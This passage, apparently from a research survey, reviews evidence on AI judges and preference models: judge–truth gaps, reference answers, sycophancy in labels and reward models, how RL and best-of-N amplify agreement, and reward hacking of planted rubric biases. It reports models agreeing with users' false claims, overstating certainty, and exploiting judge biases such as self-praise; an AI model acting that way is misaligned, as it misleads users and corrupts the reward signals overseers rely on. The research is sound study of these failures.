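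The theorem concerns evaluation. It implies that developers can't easily measure their judge–truth gap once the policy is as accurate as the judge, which is when they would most like to know it. Another result from Dorner and colleagues applies more directly to training. They consider questions with two possible answers and a judge that marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge is right on 84 questions out of 100. A policy that is right on the same 84 and 6 others disagrees with the judge only on those 6, so it scores 94. A better policy that is right on the same 84 and 11 others scores 89. A policy that copies all the judge's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100.

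If every model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge therefore ranks them in exactly the reverse order of accuracy. A successor trained on such a reward would be penalized each time it corrected one of its predecessor's errors. Real models, however, get some questions wrong that the judge gets right. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, to rank the ten best models on that test, the order was badly wrong but not reversed. Most judges also read the arguments for an answer, and a good argument might change the grade they give.

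### Tests in expert fields

Professional examinations can be used to compare an AI judge with people who grade for a living. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The models answered 50 multiple-choice questions and then wrote judgments on an invented case. The official examining committee marked the judgments.

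| Mark from the committee | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and use of legal provisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of the legal content | 30 | 23 | 5 |
| Language and style, out of 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 (pass mark 50) | 37 | 30 | 8 |

The researchers also had language models grade the written judgments, and the models' grades often differed from the committee's. Three scripts are too few to estimate how often a judge goes wrong in law, but the committee's comments describe faults that a judge would have to notice. Claude cited articles that do not exist, which anyone with a copy of the statute can discover. GPT-4.1 cited rulings that had little to do with the case. To notice that, a judge has to understand both the ruling and the dispute, which is much of what the examination tested. Two of the scripts still earned 7 out of 10 for their language, so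 a judge that responds to fluent legal prose would have found some to reward.

There is less evidence from other fields. Krumdick and colleagues cite a comparison on 25 questions in dietetics and mental health, in which GPT-4's ratings agreed only moderately with those of professionals. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess how frontier models handle the decisions of European executives, also tried one frontier model as the judge. That model behaved as earlier work on judges had described, but testing one judge can't show whether others would do better.

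### References, retrieval and checking claim by claim

Giving the judge a correct answer is the remedy with the best evidence. It also makes up for much of a judge's missing ability. In the financial test, a small judge with the experts' solutions could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

The solution need not be written by a person, so long as a person has checked it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. These are the κ values for all five judges together:

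| Reference given to the judge | Judge could answer the question | Judge could not |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Edited by people to be wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The margins of error for the first two rows overlap, so verified answers from a model may be about as good as those written by experts. Verifying is also likely to cost less, since reading a solution is usually quicker than writing one.

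Skipping the verification is risky. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. A wrong reference did the most harm on questions that the judge could otherwise have graded well (last row of the table), and it led judges to reject correct answers far more than to accept wrong ones. When judges accepted an answer that contradicted a wrong reference, the cause was usually faulty reasoning, though they occasionally detected the error and overruled the reference.

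Training with a wrong reference answer mainly fails to reward correct answers. It rewards a false answer only if the policy makes the same mistake as the reference. This is unlikely if the mistake came from an unrelated source, but much more likely if an earlier version of the policy wrote the reference. An unverified answer key written by a predecessor can therefore pass its errors directly to a successor.

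Experts can also be wrong. In the financial test, all three graders gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth in some settings, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases.

When nobody has written a reference, the judge can search for one. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. The Polish examination gives some idea of how much retrieval helps a model answer questions, and so indirectly of how many more it might be able to grade. On exam papers from earlier years, Karp and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score from 77.9% to 88.4% with an elaborate search over statutes and rulings. On the 2025 exam paper, the same system added only 2 points, or one question.

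A simpler search did better on that paper. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 72% to 78% when the query contained only the question, and to 84% when it also contained the three possible answers. Bielik's score rose from 64% to 72% and 78%, respectively. Karp and colleagues point out that a lawyer with a question would not have the possible answers to search with. A judge, however, always has at least the answer it is grading, so checking may be easier than answering here. But a search built around a false answer could bring back passages that seem to support it.

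A model can find the right passage and still answer incorrectly. Given the same passages, GPT-4.1 scored 84% and Claude scored 54%, which was lower than Claude's score without search. Karp and colleagues also cite a study of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, in which 17% to 33% of answers contained fabricated or unsupported material. The examining committee was unimpressed by the models' multiple-choice results and supposed that a person with access to all the legal texts would have scored full marks.

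For long answers, a judge can split the text into separate claims and check each one against retrieved sources. This makes a false sentence less likely to pass because the text around it is fluent, but the developer has to decide how to score claims for which no source is found. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, and the sources support six, contradict one and don't cover the other three. If the reward is the share of all claims with support, the biography scores 0.6, and the policy could raise its score by leaving out true but obscure facts. If the judge ignores the three uncovered claims, the score is 6/7, or 0.86, and the policy can pad its answers with claims that nobody can check. If the judge falls back on its own opinion and finds all three plausible, the score is 0.9, but those three verdicts are no better than the ungrounded ones in the financial test.

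A reward for accuracy alone gives full marks to an answer that makes a single safe claim, so it needs to be combined with a reward for content. The judge then has to decide how much useful content an answer contains, usually without a reference to compare it with.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examines how much evidence a judge needs and includes experiments with feedback loops. Those loops used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for feedback, and no person audited the scoring decisions, so the findings may not carry over to other judges.

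A source can also be wrong. If a cited page repeats the story about the Great Wall, it will support the policy's false answer, and a judge that only compares the answer with the page will accept it. To catch the error, the judge would have to check the page against other sources or against what it learned in training, and for an obscure date it may have neither.

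## Sycophancy in human labels, preference models and trained models

A prompt often shows what the user would like to hear, even when nothing in it settles whether an answer is true. If the person asking about the Great Wall adds, "I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure," a correct answer has to contradict them. Sycophancy means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. It suits experiments on feedback because researchers can keep the question fixed and change only the user's stated opinion.

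Labellers might mark the agreeable answer as better. A preference model trained on their labels might then learn to favour agreement, and a policy trained against that model might become even more sycophantic. The remedy depends on which stage adds the most sycophancy. Better labellers make sense if most of it comes from the labels, while lighter training makes sense if optimization is turning a slight preference into a strong one.

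### Agreement in finished assistants

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of sycophancy. In its tests, users introduced themselves, gave a view on a subject such as politics or philosophy, then asked a multiple-choice question. Larger models were more likely to repeat the answer the user seemed to favour. Some of these models had learned from human feedback on helpfulness, but the increase in sycophancy with size doesn't show that the feedback caused it, since larger models also learn more from their original training text.

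In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more natural requests. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

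The researchers' test with poems comes closest to separating sycophancy from ignorance. They chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly when asked, then requested an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting it.

Those assistants are now several generations old. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) tested 14 newer models with 3,298 messages, each pressing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. The rate at which models went along with claims that called for correction or qualification ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o agreed wrongly about 28% of the time and the later GPT-5.2 about 5%, so sycophancy does not have to grow from one generation to the next.

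A low rate of wrongful agreement on one test may not carry over to another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed wrongly in about 3% of these cases, but another Claude model had written the messages for Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which may have made them easier for Claude models to recognize. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested the same model as a tutor and found it substantially more fragile when a student defended a misconception with advanced terms from the wrong context.

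Agreement can also rise without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A comparison of a policy before and after training therefore has to use the same prompts, including the same information about the user.

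### What the labels favour

Sharma and colleagues studied what labellers had rewarded in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human labels. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum predicted which answer the labeller had chosen.

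The predictions were correct for 71.3% of pairs held back for testing, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the labels favoured agreement with the user only slightly.

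Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. The regression includes truthfulness as a separate feature to account for this, but it depends on GPT-4 identifying false answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead classified the users' claims. They applied a language-model grader to HH-RLHF, users' votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries. The grader rated how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims, whether it agreed when it should have objected, and whether it objected when the user was right.

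| Share of all pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer endorses the user more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer endorses the user less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred answer agrees wrongly | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agrees wrongly | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Only the preferred answer objects wrongly | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
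| Only the rejected answer objects wrongly | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

In all three collections, people preferred the more validating answer somewhat more often, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margin is often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when a user makes a correct factual claim. Where agreement is inappropriate, the margins shrink to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which people teach models to flatter them.

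The smaller margins offer limited reassurance. They are small mainly because the answers in at least 80% of pairs don't differ in wrongful agreement, and a preference model can't learn anything about it from those pairs. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that do differ, labellers chose the wrongly agreeing answer 58% of the time. When the answers differed in how strongly they endorsed the user, labellers chose the more validating one 59% of the time. The corresponding figures are 55% and 59% for Chatbot Arena, and 50% and 52% for Community Alignment. Labellers in the two older collections, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, therefore slightly favoured wrongful agreement when the answers differed in it.

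Correct labels can also encourage sycophancy. When only one of two Chatbot Arena answers wrongly contradicted the user, people correctly rejected that answer 74% of the time. But a preference model that can't tell whether the user is right may learn from these pairs that people reject answers that contradict the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about datasets with many valid claims, which may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

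The direction of the preference varies by type of claim. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of the more validating answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less validating answer. The small negative figures are not very reliable. The grader matched people's verdicts on about 92% of test examples, but when two other language models graded the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF pairs, agreement on which answers wrongly agreed with the user was only moderate (κ between 0.39 and 0.52). However, all three graders found a positive overall margin in every collection.

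One possible reason for the variation is who does the labelling. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because they may share the misconception in it. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its large margin on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But HH-RLHF has the larger margin overall, and when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but invited criticism, they slightly preferred the less validating answers. The collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so a proper test would need prompt writers and other people to label the same pairs of answers.

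### What the preference model learns

Sharma and colleagues next examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its training used human labels for helpfulness and a model's labels for harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong.

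The preference model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply above that one 45% of the time.

To imitate what a very capable sycophantic model might write, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic replies to each prompt and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest. These figures therefore don't describe ordinary sycophantic answers. The bare correction gave no details, so part of the 95% probably reflects a preference for fuller answers. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, although those had not gone through the same selection.

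Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. Five people judged each pair without internet access, and none of them was the user who held the misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. More labels of the same kind would therefore not remove the problem, and the preference model could have made its mistakes without exaggerating any errors in the human labels.

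Ignorance may explain some of the cases in which the preference model rejected a correction. The researchers ranked misconceptions by how likely Claude 2, a closely related model, thought they were to be true, and the hardest were those it rated most likely. A preference model with the same false belief would reject the correction even if it had no tendency to favour the user. To test whether the preference model had knowledge that its scores did not reflect, the researchers began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same preference model then favoured truthful replies more often, so it had some relevant knowledge that it had not been using to score answers.

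In a further test, the preference model chose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which chooses a truthful reply whenever there is one, would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

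Shapira and colleagues looked for the same weakness in three public preference models, all trained only on human comparisons. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three preference models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

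The different instructions may also have produced different styles, and a preference model might favour an encouraging tone whatever the content. Some prompts were also unsuitable. One of three that the researchers drew at random asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, but no answer to that question is false. The 30–40% share is therefore a rough estimate. It also means that the average score favoured correction on most prompts.

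### How training enlarges a small lead

Higher scores for agreement affect users only once something optimizes for those scores. Shapira and colleagues calculated how much this optimization changes agreement. As before, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The optimization strength s is 1/β, so a lighter penalty means a higher s.

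Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it, and let E[...] be an average over the starting policy's answers. The rescaling divides by Z = E[e^(sr)]. After training, the rate of agreement is E[A × e^(sr)] / Z. Before training it was E[A], which equals E[A] × Z / Z. Subtracting one from the other gives:

change in agreement = (E[A × e^(sr)] − E[A] × E[e^(sr)]) / Z

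The part in brackets is the covariance between agreement and the exponentiated reward, e^(sr), over the starting policy's own answers. Because Z is always positive, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average e^(sr) than corrections do, and falls if their average is lower.

Suppose that a policy agrees with a false premise 20% of the time, that every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and that the optimization strength is 2. If corrections earn 0, e^(sr) is 1 for a correction and e, or 2.718, for an agreeing answer. Z is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 1.344. The covariance is 0.2 × 2.718 − 0.2 × 1.344 = 0.275, and dividing by Z gives a change of 0.205, so agreement rises from 20% to about 40%. Calculating with odds is quicker. The odds of agreement start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by e to give 0.68, which is also a probability of about 40%.

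With the same lead of 0.5, other starting points and strengths give these rates of agreement:

| Before training | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

Training can only strengthen answers that the policy already gives, so a successor that starts from an already agreeable model has more agreement to amplify. The change, in percentage points, is smallest for a policy that almost always corrects the user. If the starting rate of agreement is p, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%.

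When optimization is weak, e^(sr) is close to 1 + sr, so the change in agreement is approximately s × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of corrections). A little optimization therefore increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average, which is the mean-gap condition. In the example, a strength of 0.1 gives an increase of 0.1 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.008, from 20% to 20.8%. At a strength of 2, the approximation predicts 36%, which is already too low.

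Under stronger optimization, rare high scores can matter more than averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 4, so corrections average only 0.2. If 20% of answers agree at the start, agreement rises to 24% at an optimization strength of 0.5 but falls to 16% at a strength of 1, because the few excellent corrections now have more influence than the many poor ones. Conversely, optimization can favor a few exceptionally persuasive sycophantic answers even if corrections score higher on average. Sharma and colleagues searched for such answers by keeping the best of 4,096.

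### Selecting the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, with ranks in place of rewards. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer is selected if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). It could be any of the N samples, so selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). Agreement therefore changes by N times the covariance between A and U^(N−1), by the same subtraction as before.

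In best-of-N selection, the size of an agreeing answer's lead over a correction doesn't matter. If a policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even by 0.01, the selected answer agrees unless all N answers are corrections. The selected answer therefore agrees 36% of the time with two answers, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen. Clamping the labels, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI, shrinks the leads and so restrains training under a KL penalty, but it would not protect against best-of-N selection if the ranking stayed the same.

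Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of these changes. They divided their prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers had the higher average score, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. Agreement rose with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This partly follows from the algebra, since the same preference model scored the answers in both steps. However, the score gap measured on one model's answers also predicted the direction of the change in another's. An existing version of the second model that had gone through reinforcement learning also agreed more often than the version before it, but that comparison doesn't link the rise to a measured gap.

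The experiments by Sharma and colleagues gave mixed results. When they used Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier assistant, the chosen answers less often agreed with a user's wrong answer or repeated a user's wrong attribution. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model came to repeat wrong attributions more often and to tailor its praise more to the user's opinion. The covariance formula is consistent with both results, because the effect of a reward depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write. Reinforcement learning also used a different mix of prompts from the tests, so its effects had to carry over to the test prompts.

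Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed to it. Sharma and colleagues point out that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it away, but the sycophancy remained.

### How a labeller's bias becomes a reward

The lead of 0.5 in the worked example was an assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that labellers prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Shapira and colleagues generalize this relation between reward and preference. For every pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, they take the probability q that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. They then average ln(q / (1 − q)) over the pairs, weighting each answer by how often the starting policy writes it. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, this average equals the gap in mean reward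 between agreeing answers and corrections.

A rough calculation suggests that even a modest bias in existing labels can matter after training. In the HH-RLHF pairs where only one answer wrongly agreed, labellers chose that answer 58% of the time. This corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points, which at a strength of 2 would raise agreement from 20% to 32%. The real effect could be quite different, because the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways, and a preference model never fits its labels perfectly.

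Counting which answers win can be misleading. If 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so outrageous that they win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average of ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is an agreeing answer's chance of winning, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Agreement therefore has a lower mean reward than correction, and weak optimization reduces agreement. A proper audit of a set of labels requires knowing how often each answer would win against its alternative, which can't be determined from a single label per pair.

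The theory assumes unlimited labels and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Human preferences also may not fit a single scale of scores. If they don't, the average and the gap may differ in sign unless the bias is large compared with the preference model's errors. Within those limits, the theory indicates fairly clearly that biased labels can create agreement's lead, that the preference model passes it on, and that optimization determines how far it spreads.

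### A penalty for agreement

If agreement earns too much reward, the obvious correction is to subtract some. Shapira and colleagues asked for the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, they looked for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They proved that there is only one, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false premise:

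λ = (1/s) × ln(average e^(sr) of agreeing answers / average e^(sr) of corrections)

If this is negative, training would reduce agreement anyway, so λ is 0. In the worked example the ratio is e, so λ is ½ × 1 = 0.5. That cancels the lead exactly, so agreement stays at 20%. The penalty leaves the relative ranking of corrections unchanged, so training can still favour the clearer ones. It also does not reduce the initial 20% agreement.

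Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts with false premises. They did not train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one.

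The formula is hard to apply in practice because it penalizes agreement only when the user is wrong, and a developer who can't check the user's claim doesn't know when that is. Penalizing agreement on every prompt would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. Agreement is also hard to detect when it takes the form of selective emphasis or a polite failure to object, so a policy trained with the penalty might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

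### When a model writes the labels

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, which might avoid the biases of human annotators. That doesn't follow from their formulas, which use only the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another and so apply equally to a language model. Replacing people with a model helps only if the model leans less towards agreement than they do.

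Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how a model's judgements can come to favour sycophantic answers. They searched a catalogue of values, such as empathy and supportiveness, for 20 that seemed likely to have this effect on a judge. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric that played it down.

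The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with GRPO on rewards from a judge that used these rubrics. After 1,000 steps, wrongful agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasized a value, 36.9% with their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasized the value led to more wrongful agreement than its opposite. The average gap grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, with no sign that it had stopped growing.

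The researchers chose these values because they expected an effect. With 20 values drawn at random, the rubrics raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can reward sycophancy, but not how often rubrics in real use do so. The effect is much smaller than the differences between companies' models.

None of these studies directly compares human and model labels for sycophancy. The preference model behind Claude 2 used a mix of both, Shapira and colleagues excluded preference models trained on AI feedback, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the human labels without training on them. Lee and colleagues trained matching policies on human and model labels but did not test whether either policy agreed with users' false claims. A direct test would have people and a model label the same answers to prompts with known false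 premises, then train otherwise identical policies on each set of labels.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system involved feedback from people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model overly agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals, which include users' ratings of individual answers. Sycophancy can therefore arise without an AI judge, so finding it in a successor does not by itself show that it came from an earlier model's verdicts.

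## Graders of open-ended answers that reward confidence and self-praise

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that had graded many of its own answers during training. A program can check an answer in mathematics or competitive programming, but not a research report, which is the Kimi announcement's example of a task with no checkable answer. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot had the model judge itself against written rubrics on such tasks.

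### A model that ranks its own answers

The model writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as the critic and compares them in pairs. The resulting ranking determines each answer's reward.

The critic uses three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics set out Moonshot's general values for an assistant, prescriptive rubrics forbid certain tricks for winning reward, and rubrics written by Moonshot's staff cover particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the critic may weigh the rubric against its existing preferences.

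The critic learned those preferences from public and in-house preference labels, on which Moonshot trained it before reinforcement learning began. Moonshot then keeps updating the critic with results from the policy's practice on tasks with checkable answers. The Kimi Team expect that learning to recognize good solutions in mathematics and code will also make the critic a better judge of other writing.

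This should help the judge keep up with the policy in mathematics and code, but the skill may not carry over to research reports, whose claims are often harder to check. A program that marks only the final result right or wrong also gives the critic no examples of when an answer should express doubt.

Moonshot trained a separate judge to find sentences with factual claims that the material supplied with the prompt does not support. The reward therefore depends partly on truth, but only when there is material to check the answer against.

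An appendix to *Kimi K2* lists the three core rubrics, which reward clarity and relevance, fluent and engaged conversation, and an objective and grounded manner. None of them covers correctness. "Grounded" here means a neutral tone, without flattery or remarks about the conversation itself. Two prescriptive rules forbid opening with a compliment or explaining why the answer is good.

According to the appendix, these rubrics may favour answers that "appear confident and assertive" even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. This is partly because the prescriptive rules prohibit hedges such as "I might be wrong" and other self-assessment, and partly because the rubrics reward a single decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation or an explanation. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

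The appendix presents this as a possible side effect and does not measure it. The risk is real because K2 often doesn't know the facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 31.0% correctly, compared with 27.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 42.3% for GPT-4.1. These figures don't separate confident errors from admissions of ignorance, so they can't show whether the rule against hedging had an effect.

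### What a hedge costs an answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how much five public preference models favor confidence, including the top model in a standard ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. In their view, a sound preference model should rank a firm correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a firm wrong one. So a firm yes to the question about the Great Wall should score lower than a hesitant yes.

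All five models tended to score firm wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

Suppose such a judge gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts 0.2 for a hedge. If an answer has probability p of being right, the policy's expected reward is p for stating it firmly and p − 0.2 for hedging. The policy could therefore learn never to hedge, even when p is only 10%.

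Suppose a judge gives 1 for a firm right answer, 0.5 for a hedged right answer, 0 for a hedged wrong answer and −1 for a firm wrong answer, following the ranking that Fein and colleagues recommend. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 2p − 1 when firm and 0.5p when hedged, so the firm version has the higher expected reward only when p is above two-thirds. But the judge can apply this scheme only if it can identify the right answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges often can't.

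In a second test, adapted from earlier work by Leng and colleagues, Fein and colleagues labeled correct answers as low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label each preference model scored highest. The preferred label should be higher on questions where the model can pick out the right answer. The correlation between the preferred label and the model's ability to pick out the right answer would be 1 if they matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated.

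The researchers also tested sycophancy by having the user suggest an answer. They used only questions that the preference model got right without a suggestion, which largely rules out ignorance as the reason for siding with the user.

| Preference model | Correlation of preferred confidence with being right | Sides with user's wrong answer | Sides with user's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 24% | 96% |
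| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, sided with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The newer models did better, but even the best sided with the user's wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions.

Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 words, with correct answers of either 171 or 477 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but often chose it when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was long, apparently because the attempt had created a bias against long answers.

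To remove the penalty for hedging, the researchers collected each preference model's internal activations for answers that were identical except for the hedge. They took the difference between the average activations with and without the hedge as a direction, and removed the part of every activation that lay along it. The models then scored firm answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the penalty had obscured. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

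The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much policies pick up these biases in training. The five models are also small and score answers without a rubric, so the figures may not apply to a critic like K2's.

### Biases planted in a judge

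A judge's bias affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens by adding known biases to a judge. An ordinary judge scored each answer against a rubric, and the answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was specific words (lexical), a particular layout (format), a phrase of blessing (tone), or praise for the answer (self-praise).

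Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instructions with detailed requirements) and HealthBench (questions about health). They tested four biases on each set, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the total reward had clearly separated from the ordinary judge's score and the feature favored by the bias had become common among high-scoring answers.

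| Prompts and planted bias | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

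The test scores come from a benchmark in the same field as the training prompts. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4, and every bias the model exploited left it with a lower score than that. All three biases left the model worse on instructions than it had been before training, but only self-praise did so on health.

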